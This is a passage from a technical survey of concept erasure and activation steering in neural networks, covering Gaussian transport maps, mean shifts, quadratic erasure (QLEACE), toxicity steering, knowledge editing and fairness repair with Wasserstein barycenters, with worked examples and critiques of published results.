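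Covariance matters even to a linear predictor such as logistic regression, because a true positive rate is the share of people whose score exceeds a threshold, and that share depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Suppose the men's and women's scores for a profession are both Gaussian with mean 0, but have standard deviations of 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1, the classifier would correctly identify 16% of the men and 31% of the women. The Gaussian map equalizes the spread between men and women overall, but not within each profession, which may be why part of the gap in true positive rates remains.

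Singh and colleagues also sampled 1,000 biographies and checked how many of each one's nearest neighbors, measured by the angle between vectors, had the same gender label. After the Gaussian map, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbors did, while the mean shift left more clustering by gender. They treat 52% as the chance level because 52% of the biographies are men's. Chance is actually about 50%, because a random neighbor has the same label 52% of the time for men's biographies and 48% of the time for women's. The result is still close to chance, which the theorem on expected bias by neighbors does not guarantee.

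### Dialect in tweets

For the second experiment, Singh and colleagues used tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English, with the sentiment inferred from emojis. They drew ten subsets, each half positive and half negative, and half in each dialect. What varied was the share of African-American English tweets with positive sentiment, from 50% to 95%. In the most skewed subset, a classifier could therefore get 95% of the sentiments right by recognizing the dialect alone. They moved the Standard American English states of Llama 2 onto the African-American English ones and trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment. Four of the ten subsets show the pattern:

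| Positive share in African-American English | Gap: no edit | Gap: mean shift | Gap: Gaussian map | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean shift | Accuracy: Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

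Without an edit, the gap grows as the data become more skewed. Both maps greatly reduce it. Matching the covariance adds nothing here, and the mean shift leaves the smaller gap in seven of the ten subsets.

The loss of accuracy is large, although Singh and colleagues call it moderate. Some loss is expected because the unedited classifier can use dialect as a shortcut. But 64.7% is far below the 84.5% that the unedited classifier reaches on balanced data, where dialect gives no information about sentiment. (The 84.5% comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 75.9%, and other accuracies also differ between the two.)

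A simple model accounts for most of this, in which each hidden state is the sum of a part for dialect, a part for sentiment, and noise. In the most skewed subset, 95% of the African-American English tweets are positive and 5% of the Standard American English tweets are, so the difference between the dialect means includes 90% of the difference between the positive and negative means. Adding the dialect difference to the hidden states of the Standard American English tweets, nearly all of which are negative, makes them look positive. The distance between the positive and negative means shrinks to a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of its value within each dialect, where $p$ is the positive share of the African-American English tweets. This fraction is 1 for balanced data, 0.64 at 80% and 0.19 at 95%. If the two sentiment classes are roughly Gaussian, accuracy should fall from 84.5% to about 74% at the 80%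 share and 58% at the 95% share. The reported figures after the mean shift are 73.6% and 64.7%.

This is the conflict that He and colleagues described for hospital images: when the attribute and the task are correlated, equalizing the overall means removes much of the linear signal for the task. Losing that signal also makes the smaller gaps less impressive, because a classifier that ignored its input would have no gap.

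Singh and colleagues do not explain why covariance mattered for biographies and not for tweets. The language model can't be the whole reason, since Llama 2 produced the vectors in both experiments. The concept can't be either, since for GPT-2 the mean shift accounted for most of the effect on gender too. A likely explanation is the design of the tweet experiment. Its subsets differ only in how often each dialect occurs with each sentiment, which creates bias mainly by making dialect a useful linear clue, and a mean shift removes that clue. The biographies cover 28 professions of very different sizes and gender balances, so differences in covariance can affect the results in more ways. The benefit of the Gaussian map on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its benefit on another.

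### Steering gender also changes professions

The same entanglement appears when the map steers generated text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes Gaussian maps from men's to women's biographies for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. The maps are fitted on 15,000 pairs at layer 16, where preliminary tests had shown promise in changing pronouns from male to female, and are applied at every token. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) repeats this intervention in GPT-2 XL and cites an earlier finding that it can also change other attributes, most notably the person's profession, because of biases in the model and the training data.

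*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) shows such side effects in words by converting edited vectors back into text. When a variant of the Gaussian map moves men's biographies to women's, the words that lose the most probability include "he" and "his", but also "engineer" and "developer". The words that gain the most include "she's" and "female", but also "nurses", "parenting" and "maternity".

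An accurate transport map should produce these changes. If nurses are more common among the women in the data, then a map that reproduces the women's distribution has to change some of the men's profession to nurse. The optimal map keeps such changes small on average but can't avoid them. Changing gender alone would require fitting a separate map within each profession, or balancing the professions before fitting.

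### Toxicity in GPT-2's continuations

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from the web that researchers use as prompts to test whether a model continues them with toxic text. Singh and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic prompts and had GPT-2 large write 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. The Perspective API, an online service, scored each continuation by the estimated probability that a reader would find it toxic. Two measures summarize the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability, as the benchmark defines it, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

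They fitted both maps to the last layer's states for online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and applied them at every step of generation. This layer feeds only into the output matrix, so the edit changes the next token's probabilities and can affect later text only through the tokens already chosen. In the main experiment, they moved only the states that the nearest-mean rule selected. They also tried moving every state.

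The table also includes two measures of perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The first is the perplexity of the continuations under the larger GPT-2 XL, where lower values suggest more fluent text. The second is the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which rises if the edit makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Edit | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
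|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift, selected states | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gaussian map, selected states | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift, all states | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Gaussian map, all states | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

When both are applied only to selected states, the Gaussian map reduces toxicity more than the mean shift does, but it also raises both perplexities more. The mean shift applied to all states scores close to the Gaussian map applied to selected ones on all four measures, so some of the Gaussian map's advantage may come from making a larger edit. Singh and colleagues did not vary the steering strength, which would have shown whether the Gaussian map removes more toxicity for the same loss of fluency.

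Several methods that involve more training did better. DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of models fine-tuned on toxic and non-toxic text, had a toxicity probability of 0.02 and a perplexity of 27.2. Goodtriever, which retrieves examples during generation, had 0.04 and 27.1. Further training of GPT-2 on non-toxic text gave 0.09 and 30.3, almost the same as the Gaussian map. The Gaussian map needs neither fine-tuning nor gradients during generation, while every competing method needs at least one of the two.

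Singh and colleagues suggest that the maps fell short partly because they were fitted to the last token of each complete comment, whose state has the whole comment as context, but were used during generation mostly on tokens in the middle of a sentence. The mean shift adds the same vector to every state. The Gaussian map also stretches each state's deviation from the source mean, by factors that reflect how the states of finished comments vary. Mid-sentence states may lie far from that mean in directions where finished comments hardly differ, and the stretch can be quite wrong there. One of the published samples ends by repeating the word "science", although a single sample can't show that the map caused this.

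### Retests on models with seven to eight billion parameters

Two 2026 studies use the Gaussian map as a baseline for newer steering methods. In *ODESTEER*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on four models, steering every newly generated token at a single layer. They measured toxicity with the Perspective score, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Gaussian map |
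|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.257 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.203 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.176 |

The Gaussian map lowered toxicity by 5 to 14% with almost no change in perplexity, and its toxicity scores were always within 0.01 of those from the mean-difference method. Zhao and colleagues propose a nonlinear method that follows the gradient of an estimated density ratio between the two classes in many small steps. It lowered the scores to between 0.109 and 0.188.

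Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, repeated the test on the same four models. They fitted the methods to 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments and evaluated them on 500 toxic prompts. The Gaussian map again reduced the toxicity score by only 6 to 9%. This time the mean difference did much better. It reduced the score from 0.207 to 0.167 on Mistral-7B and from 0.218 to 0.152 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the Gaussian map reduced it to 0.192 and 0.198. The perplexity of the text rose by about 0.4 and 1.1 points.

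The comparison was uneven, however. Dalili and colleagues tried several steering strengths for the mean difference, up to 23 on Falcon-7B, and reported the best for each model and task. They ran methods without a strength setting, such as the Gaussian map, as originally published. On Falcon-7B, a high strength let the mean difference cut toxicity from 0.255 to 0.076, but it also raised perplexity from 15.4 to 75.6. Multiplying the displacement $T(h)-h$ by a constant would give the Gaussian map a strength setting too. These results show only that a tuned mean difference can outperform an untuned Gaussian map.

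The larger effect on GPT-2 is also hard to compare with the later ones. Singh and colleagues used non-toxic prompts, edited the last layer, and counted the prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. A modest drop in each continuation's chance of being toxic can greatly reduce that count. For example, if that chance fell from 1.1% to 0.4%, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation would fall from about 25% to about 10%.

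Zhao and colleagues also tested the Gaussian map on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In all four models, answers were more often truthful but less often informative with the Gaussian map than with the mean difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, 59.0% of answers were truthful and 91.4% informative with the Gaussian map, compared with 53.2% and 97.2% with the mean difference.

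### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes what a model states about a fact, such as who the US president is, without retraining the model. Most editing methods start from one prompt, such as "The US president is", and the new answer. The edit then often fails when someone words the question differently or asks about a consequence, such as the name of the president's son. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the fact as a distribution of prompts and fits a Gaussian map for each edit.

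They have a language model write about 100 paraphrases of the prompt, each phrased so that the answer comes next. They also add prompts about the consequences of the edit, to test whether it carries over to them. The source states are the last layer's states at the final token of these prompts, some of which are preceded by an instruction to repeat the sentence with the old answer. For the target states, they precede the same prompts with an instruction to repeat the sentence with the new answer and not mention the old one. The unedited model then tends to give the new answer, so its states serve as examples of what the map should produce. After fitting, the map replaces the instruction by moving the final state of a new prompt, and the model continues from there.

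The map should apply only to prompts about the edited fact, so Scialanga and colleagues use it only when the prompt's embedding lies within a fixed Euclidean distance of the center of the source prompts' embeddings. Increasing this distance covers more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts. Each fact has its own map, so an edit can be undone by deleting its map, which is simpler than undoing an edit that rewrites the model's weights.

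The main test uses the first 2,000 edits in Counterfact, a benchmark of invented facts. Accuracy is the success rate on the original prompt, generality is the success rate on paraphrases, and specificity is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers the edit leaves unchanged. ROME rewrites weights in one layer, while activation addition adds the difference between the states of a single pair of prompts. The mean shift uses the same prompts and radius as SAKE, so it has the same specificity.

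| Method | GPT-2 XL: accuracy | Generality | Specificity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.55 | 73.70 | 82.67 | 99.95 | 68.20 | 93.48 |
| Activation addition | 85.00 | 29.78 | 82.75 | 90.10 | 33.65 | 81.45 |
| Mean shift | 85.05 | 35.45 | 84.52 | 91.05 | 40.73 | 85.59 |
| SAKE | 97.00 | 84.85 | 84.52 | 97.70 | 82.03 | 85.59 |

SAKE is slightly less accurate than ROME on the original prompt and considerably better on paraphrases, though on Llama 2 it affects more unrelated prompts. In a test of 150 edits to GPT-2 XL with two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new answer, the model kept that answer 98.67% of the time under both kinds with SAKE, compared with 33.33% and 14.00% with ROME. On questions that combine the edited fact with another relation of the same subject, SAKE's accuracy was 50.00% with GPT-2 XL and 44.32% with Llama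 2, compared with 38.62% and 27.51% for ROME. Scialanga and colleagues note that SAKE doesn't handle reversed relations, where the prompt gives the answer and asks for the subject.

Generality more than doubles in both models when the Gaussian map replaces the mean shift, which is the strongest result for covariance matching in any of these experiments. The gains vary more on the three kinds of question that test consequences of the edit. The Gaussian map beats the mean shift by only one or two points on each kind for GPT-2 XL, and by 3 to 24 points for Llama 2.

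However, each covariance is estimated from very few samples. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates per state and Llama 2 7B has 4,096. A hundred target states can vary in at most 99 independent directions, and even with two source states per paraphrase, the two sets together span fewer than 300. To make the matrices invertible, the software adds a constant to the diagonal of both covariances, 0.01 for GPT-2 XL and 0.5 for Llama 2. The two covariances are then identical in every direction perpendicular to both samples, so the map applies only the mean shift there. Within the sampled directions, the constant limits how much the map can stretch or shrink. If the target has variance 1 along a shared principal axis and the source has none, the map stretches deviations along that axis by a factor of about 10 with the smaller constant and 1.7 with the larger. In the opposite case, it shrinks them by the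 same factors.

Shrinking may explain much of the gain on paraphrases. The instruction in front of each target prompt states the new answer, so the target states may well resemble one another more than the source states do. A map that matches their covariance would then move the states of differently worded prompts closer together, around a point where the model gives the new answer. The mean shift would preserve the differences between those states, and the model would still give the old answer for some of them. Scialanga and colleagues credit the gain to a better match with the target distribution, but they did not test the simplest alternatives, which are a stronger mean shift and moving every state most of the way to the target mean. Both need only means, which can be estimated from a hundred sentences far better than a covariance matrix with millions of entries.

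## Quadratic erasure: moving every class to a common mean and covariance

The Gaussian map moves one class onto another, which suits steering. Erasure often has no natural target, and there may be ten or more classes to merge. Any common mean and covariance would do, and Quirke and Belrose worked out which choice moves the data least. They named the resulting method QLEACE, for quadratic LEACE. When they trained image classifiers on data edited this way, some networks learned the classes better than from the original images.

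### What polynomial predictors can recover

A polynomial predictor of degree $N$ scores each class with a polynomial of degree $N$ in the coordinates of the representation. Degree 1 gives the affine predictors. For a yes-or-no concept, a degree-2 predictor computes $x^\top A x + b^\top x + c$, so it can also use squares of coordinates and products of pairs. A moment of order $n$ is the average of a product of $n$ coordinates. The first-order moments make up the mean, and the first- and second-order moments together determine the covariance.

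Quirke and Belrose proved that if all classes have the same moments up to order $N$, then for any convex loss, no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The proof is the same as in *LEACE*, except that a class's average output depends on its moments up to order $N$ instead of only on its mean.

The converse holds for cross-entropy. Take two classes, let $p$ be the share of the first, and start from the best constant guess. Now add to the first class's score a small multiple of $q(x)$, a product of at most $N$ coordinates. The expected loss changes at the rate

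$$p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid \text{class 2}] - \mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid \text{class 1}]\big).$$

If the two averages differ, a small multiple with the right sign lowers the loss. So when no polynomial of degree $N$ has a lower loss than the constant guess, all moments up to order $N$ agree. The theorem covers any number of classes. It also covers other losses with bounded derivatives, provided that the derivative with respect to a class's score is never zero for examples outside that class and doesn't depend on which other class they belong to.

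Classes with equal means and covariances can still be completely distinguishable. Suppose the first class takes the value 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, while the second takes the value −2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. Both have mean 0 and variance 2, so quadratic predictors gain nothing. But the cubic $x^3 - 3x$ equals 2 throughout the first class and −2 throughout the second. The theorem also concerns loss rather than accuracy. In this example, with classes of equal size, assigning negative numbers to the first class and positive ones to the second is right two thirds of the time.

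### The barycenter

Let class $i$ have share $p_i$, mean $m_i$ and full-rank covariance $S_i$, and fix a candidate for the common mean and covariance. By the Gelbrich bound, the Gaussian map gives class $i$ this mean and covariance with the smallest possible mean squared displacement, whatever the shape of the class. That displacement equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians, one with the moments of class $i$ and one with the candidate moments. Averaging these squared distances with weights $p_i$ gives the overall mean squared displacement. The distribution that minimizes such a weighted average is called the barycenter, just as the weighted mean of several points minimizes the weighted average squared distance to them. The barycenter of Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so its mean and covariance are the common moments that minimize the overall displacement.

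The barycenter's mean is the overall mean of the data, $\bar m = \sum_i p_i m_i$. Its covariance is the only positive definite solution of

$$\bar S = \sum_i p_i \big(\bar S^{1/2} S_i \bar S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

Let $H_i$ be the matrix of the Gaussian map from the barycenter to class $i$. Multiplying both sides of this equation by $\bar S^{-1/2}$ on the left and right gives $\sum_i p_i H_i = I$. So if you send a point of the barycenter to its counterpart in every class, the weighted average of the counterparts is the original point. Otherwise, moving each point to that average would lower the cost.

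The unknown $\bar S$ appears on both sides of the equation, which generally has to be solved by iteration. In *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (2015), Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues start from any positive definite covariance, send each point to the average of its counterparts, compute the new covariance, and repeat. They proved that this converges to $\bar S$. With random covariances in 50 dimensions, their method took about 32 rounds on average for two classes and 14 for twenty. An older method, which repeatedly substitutes the current estimate into the right-hand side of the equation, took about 186 rounds for two classes and 27 for twenty.

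QLEACE then applies a separate Gaussian map to each class:

$$T_i(h) = \bar m + W_i(h - m_i),$$

where $W_i$ is the inverse of $H_i$.

No other procedure that gives all classes the same mean and covariance moves the data less on average, even if it is nonlinear.

In one dimension, with class standard deviations $s_i$, moving every class to a common mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ requires a mean squared displacement of $\sum_i p_i\big((m-m_i)^2 + (s-s_i)^2\big)$. This is smallest when $m$ and $s$ are the weighted averages of the class means and standard deviations. Suppose three quarters of the data belong to class A, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest to class B, with mean 8 and standard deviation 5. The barycenter has mean $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 8 = 2$ and standard deviation $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$. QLEACE sends a number $x$ in class A to $2 + 2x$ and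 a number $x$ in class B to $2 + 0.4(x-8)$.

The average squared movement is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ in class A and $6^2 + 3^2 = 45$ in class B, or 15 overall. Moving only class B, a quarter of the data, onto class A with a single Gaussian map would give an average squared movement of 80 in class B, or 20 overall. The common variance of 4 is below 7, the weighted average of the two class variances. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved that the barycenter's total variance is always below this average unless all the covariances are equal, so QLEACE usually reduces the average variance within classes.

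### How separate maps reveal the class

QLEACE needs the label of every input and, like the Gaussian map, can add information about that label. For example, suppose two classes are equally common and a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 255, with mean 100 and standard deviation 40 in class A, and mean 120 and standard deviation 60 in class B. QLEACE moves both classes to the barycenter, which has mean 110 and standard deviation 50. A black pixel has the value 0 in both classes before the edit, but −15 in class A and 10 in class B afterwards. A white pixel goes from 255 in both classes to about 304 in class A and 223 in class B.

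The means and covariances agree exactly, so the new clue lies only in third and higher moments. Hidden states could acquire similar clues because many language models rescale them to a fixed length before each block of computation. States taken after this step lie on a sphere, apart from a fixed stretch of each coordinate, and a separate affine map for each class would turn that surface into a different ellipsoid.

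A function that treats all inputs alike cannot add information about their labels. Quirke and Belrose therefore also propose ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE). It first applies LEACE to equalize the means. It then finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average class covariance, removes the direction in which the difference is largest, and repeats this in the remaining directions. In one of their experiments, it removed 15 directions. The method loses all the information in the removed directions and still leaves some differences in covariance.

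If the covariances of two classes differ by an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $D$, any label-free affine map that equalizes them must discard at least half of the dimensions. An affine map with matrix $P$ turns the difference into $PDP^\top$. For that to be zero, $D$ must send every row of $P$ to a vector perpendicular to all the rows. The span of the rows and its image under $D$ are then perpendicular, and they have the same dimension because $D$ is invertible, so neither can have more than $d/2$ dimensions.

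Their third method edits the dataset directly by numerical optimization. It minimizes a weighted sum of the differences between class means, the differences between class covariances, and the distance from the original images, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The edited images remain easy to recognize, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE make them harder to recognize. But the optimization produces no map for new inputs, so it can't edit the hidden states of a running model.

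### The order in which networks learn moments

Quirke and Belrose wanted to know whether networks still learn when the simplest statistical differences between classes are removed. Earlier work suggested that networks rely on these differences first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers use the mean and covariance of their inputs before they use higher-order statistics. In *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), two-layer networks trained on synthetic data learn about the mean, then the covariance, then higher-order structure, with long plateaus in between.

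Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this with Gaussian maps. They trained networks on ordinary images, then edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. A network that classified images only by these two moments would assign the edited images to the target class. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Later in training the share fell, often below 10%, as the networks came to rely on features that the maps had not changed.

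They found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For text, the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs correspond to low-order moments. The models' loss reached its first low point earlier on random text with realistic single-token frequencies than on random text with realistic pair frequencies.

### Training on erased images

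If networks learn from means and covariances first, removing class differences in both should slow learning more than removing differences in means alone. Quirke and Belrose tested this on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFARNet (a larger set with higher resolution) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They trained plain feedforward networks and LeNets (small convolutional networks) on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged over five random seeds.

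They measured difficulty by prequential description length, the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training examples. This area is large when a network needs many examples or never reaches a low loss. The table gives the values for CIFAR-10 with every pixel coordinate scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Direct optimization | QLEACE |
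|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

For the two simpler networks, QLEACE makes the images much harder to learn than LEACE does. But for ConvNeXt it cuts the description length to a third of its value on unedited data, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. In the first epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, QLEACE slowed ConvNeXt and Swin more than any other edit. After about 16 epochs their loss fell sharply, and both ended with a lower loss than on the original images. Swin's description length does not reflect this lower final loss because it also counts the long early phase of high loss.

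The late, sudden drop fits the explanation that the networks first learned what they could from the simpler clues and then began using the traces of the separate maps. Even simple networks can use these traces. On CIFARNet, quadratic erasure backfired for all the feedforward networks with two or three layers. Each CIFARNet image has four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, which may give a simple network more traces to combine.

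The other two methods did not backfire in this way, although Quirke and Belrose attribute backfiring to all their quadratic methods in the paper's conclusion. However, they often hindered learning less than expected. On images without the scaling, ALF-QLEACE usually increased the description length less than LEACE did, even though its first step is LEACE. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions helps training by partly normalizing the data. They introduced the scaling to test this, but the results were ambiguous. In the table, data erased with ALF-QLEACE is harder to learn than data erased with LEACE for the feedforward network and slightly easier for ConvNeXt, while the differences for LeNet and Swin are within the variation between runs. Direct optimization slowed learning for every architecture, but it slowed feedforward networks much less than QLEACE did, possibly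 because some quadratic information remained.

Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable and advise caution in using them. LEACE, by contrast, consistently made learning harder for every architecture they tried.

### Removing covariance differences from language models

Those experiments trained networks from scratch on edited images. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested a simpler label-free edit on middle-layer hidden states from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, the edit removed the two directions in which the class covariances differed most. The concepts were sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response.

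They then trained a small neural network to predict the concept from the edited states. After LEACE alone, it was on average 18.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common class. Removing the two directions reduced this advantage to 8.9 points. The advantage was close to zero for sycophancy, but still 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety. To check for side effects, they also predicted a second property of each text, such as the person's profession. Accuracy on this property fell by more than one point in 9 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, compared with one after LEACE alone.

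Differences in covariance therefore account for much of the leakage that remains after LEACE in these models. Removing more than two directions did not reduce the leakage further and began to harm the second property. Avitan and colleagues regard the later directions as noise. The remaining leakage probably comes from higher-order structure, or from small covariance differences spread over many directions. Avitan and colleagues removed nearly all of it by repeatedly training a nonlinear classifier and moving the states so that the classifier fails.

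### Third and higher moments

The polynomial theorems hold for every degree, so matching third moments as well would prevent cubic predictors from working. No comparable formula matches these moments, partly because affine maps are not flexible enough. In one dimension, an increasing affine map can change the mean and standard deviation but leaves the skewness, the standardized third moment, unchanged. In $d$ dimensions, an affine map has $d^2 + d$ parameters, but there are roughly $d^3/6$ distinct third moments.

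Minimizing the average squared movement no longer gives a sensible map either. Moving one point in a million from 0 to 100 raises the third moment by 1, but the average squared movement is only 0.01. Moving one point in a billion from 0 to 1,000 raises the third moment by the same amount, with an average squared movement of 0.001. Third moments can therefore be adjusted with arbitrarily little average movement by sending a few points very far away, so no map attains the minimum. Such an edit would satisfy the theorem while leaving nearly all the data as recognizable as before. Second moments can't be adjusted this way, because the average squared movement limits how much they can change.

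The number of moments is also a problem. At $d = 768$, the width of BERT's smaller version, a covariance matrix has 589,824 entries. The third moments form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with $768^3 = 452{,}984{,}832$ entries, of which about 76 million are distinct. Storing this tensor takes under 2 gigabytes, but estimating it is much harder, since 7,000 hidden states contain only 5.4 million numbers. Avitan and colleagues stopped at second moments because estimates of higher-order tensors are unstable with a sample of about that size. The third-moment tensor has 69 billion entries at a width of 4,096, and the fourth-moment tensor has 348 billion even at 768.

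Belrose and colleagues generated synthetic images that matched CIFARNet's first three moments. Each image has 12,288 coordinates, so the full third-moment tensor would have taken up nearly eight terabytes. They worked on one slice of it at a time, which took 36 hours on a single graphics processor. Matching only the first two moments took about a minute on a similar processor.

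## Matching whole distributions to remove a concept or a group difference

Classes with equal means and covariances can still differ in ways that a flexible predictor can detect, and matching higher moments one by one soon becomes impractical. The alternative is to give every class the same distribution. Much of the theory comes from fairness research, where the data are usually records about people and the classes are groups such as men and women.

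### What identical distributions guarantee

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same region. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If two groups are equally common, the best possible predictor of the group is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + d_{TV}).$$

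del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved the equivalent formula for the error rate. (A 2019 version of the paper lists Paula Gordaliza first.) The best predictor guesses whichever group has the higher density at each point. If the groups have the same distribution, no predictor beats chance, however complex it is. This also limits what other models can do with the mapped data. A hiring model that sees nothing else will recommend the same share of each group, a property that fairness researchers call demographic parity.

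An approximate map gives no such guarantee. Suppose it leaves one group's values at even thousandths and the other's at the neighbouring odd thousandths. The Wasserstein-2 distance is then about 0.001, but the last digit identifies the group every time, so the total variation distance is 1. A small Wasserstein distance does limit smooth predictors, because if a predictor's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its average outputs for the two groups differ by at most $L\,W_2$. But $L$ can be very large for a deep network.

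Group differences can also remain when group labels are wrong. Suppose the maps are exact, but the classifier that chooses which one to apply is wrong for 3.2% of each group, the overall error rate of Singh and colleagues' gender classifier. The total variation distance between the mapped groups can then reach 0.064, so a predictor could identify the group up to 53.2% of the time. Errors in the labels used to fit the maps can leave larger differences, because the maps then equalize the labelled groups rather than the true ones. If those labels were random, the two labelled groups would already have the same distribution, and the maps would change nothing.

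### Repairing data toward the barycenter

del Barrio and colleagues study total repair, which sends every group to the barycenter of all the groups by optimal transport. With two groups, this requires only the map $T$ from one to the other. If the groups have shares $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, a point $x$ in the first group goes to $\pi_0 x + \pi_1 T(x)$. The average squared movement over both groups is $\pi_0\pi_1 W_2^2$, the smallest that makes the groups identical.

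The case for the barycenter rests on a bound on the loss of accuracy. Suppose the probability of the outcome depends only on the features and changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Repair then raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most $2K\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}\,W_2$. The published bound has an unnecessary extra factor of $\sqrt2$, and its last line contains a misprint. The published result also covers outcomes that depend on the group in other ways, but it can fail for them. For example, if the group alone determines the outcome and the features are pure noise, the features have the same distribution in both groups, so the bound is zero. But a classifier given the group is always right, while one given only the features may be right just half the time.

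Real samples usually differ in size, so the optimal coupling splits points between several destinations. Moving each point to the average of its destinations leaves the two repaired samples slightly different, while replacing each point with weighted copies, one per destination, makes them identical. del Barrio and colleagues compared these options on census records, using five numerical attributes to predict whether a person earns over \$50,000. They trained classifiers on the original data and repaired only the 2,500 test records. The ratio in the table is the share of women predicted to earn over \$50,000 divided by the same share for men.

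| Repair of the test data | Logistic regression: ratio, error | Random forest: ratio, error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 20.6% | 0.48, 16.8% |
| Each attribute separately | 0.94, 21.3% | 1.09, 21.5% |
| Average destination | 0.94, 21.8% | 1.10, 22.7% |
| Weighted copies | 1.00, 20.8% | 1.00, 20.5% |

Exact parity barely reduces the performance of logistic regression but reduces the random forest's by nearly four points. The coupling covers only the records used to compute it, so it cannot be used directly to repair a new person's record. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the repair to new points by interpolating smoothly between the known ones. In the experiments of *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), neural methods for estimating the barycenter tended to preserve accuracy but leave some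 disparity, while methods that work directly with the samples tended to remove more of the disparity but lose accuracy.

When total repair reduces accuracy too much, one can move each point only part of the way, but this may leave the groups fully distinguishable. Suppose two groups are spread evenly over intervals of length 1 whose centres are 10 apart. After every point moves 90% of the way, the intervals still do not overlap, so a predictor can identify every member's group. After 95%, it is still right 75% of the time. del Barrio and colleagues propose choosing at random, for each point, whether to move it all the way or leave it alone. If 90% of the points move, the best predictor is right at most 55% of the time. For logistic regression on the census data, the confidence interval for the ratio reached 0.8, a common legal benchmark, at a repair strength of 0.3 with the random method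 and 0.55 with partial movement. Reducing the steering strength of a transport map also moves every state only part of the way, so it too can leave a concept fully recoverable.

### Fair predictions from quantile maps

If the goal is only to make a model's predictions fair, the problem is much easier. A regression model outputs a single number, and on a line the exact map only requires sorting. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, used this to find the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity. Let $f(x,s)$ be the best unrestricted prediction for a person with features $x$ in group $s$. Let $F_s(t)$ be the share of that group's predictions at or below $t$, $Q_s$ the group's quantile function, and $p_s$ its share of the population. If each group's predictions have a density, the best fair prediction is

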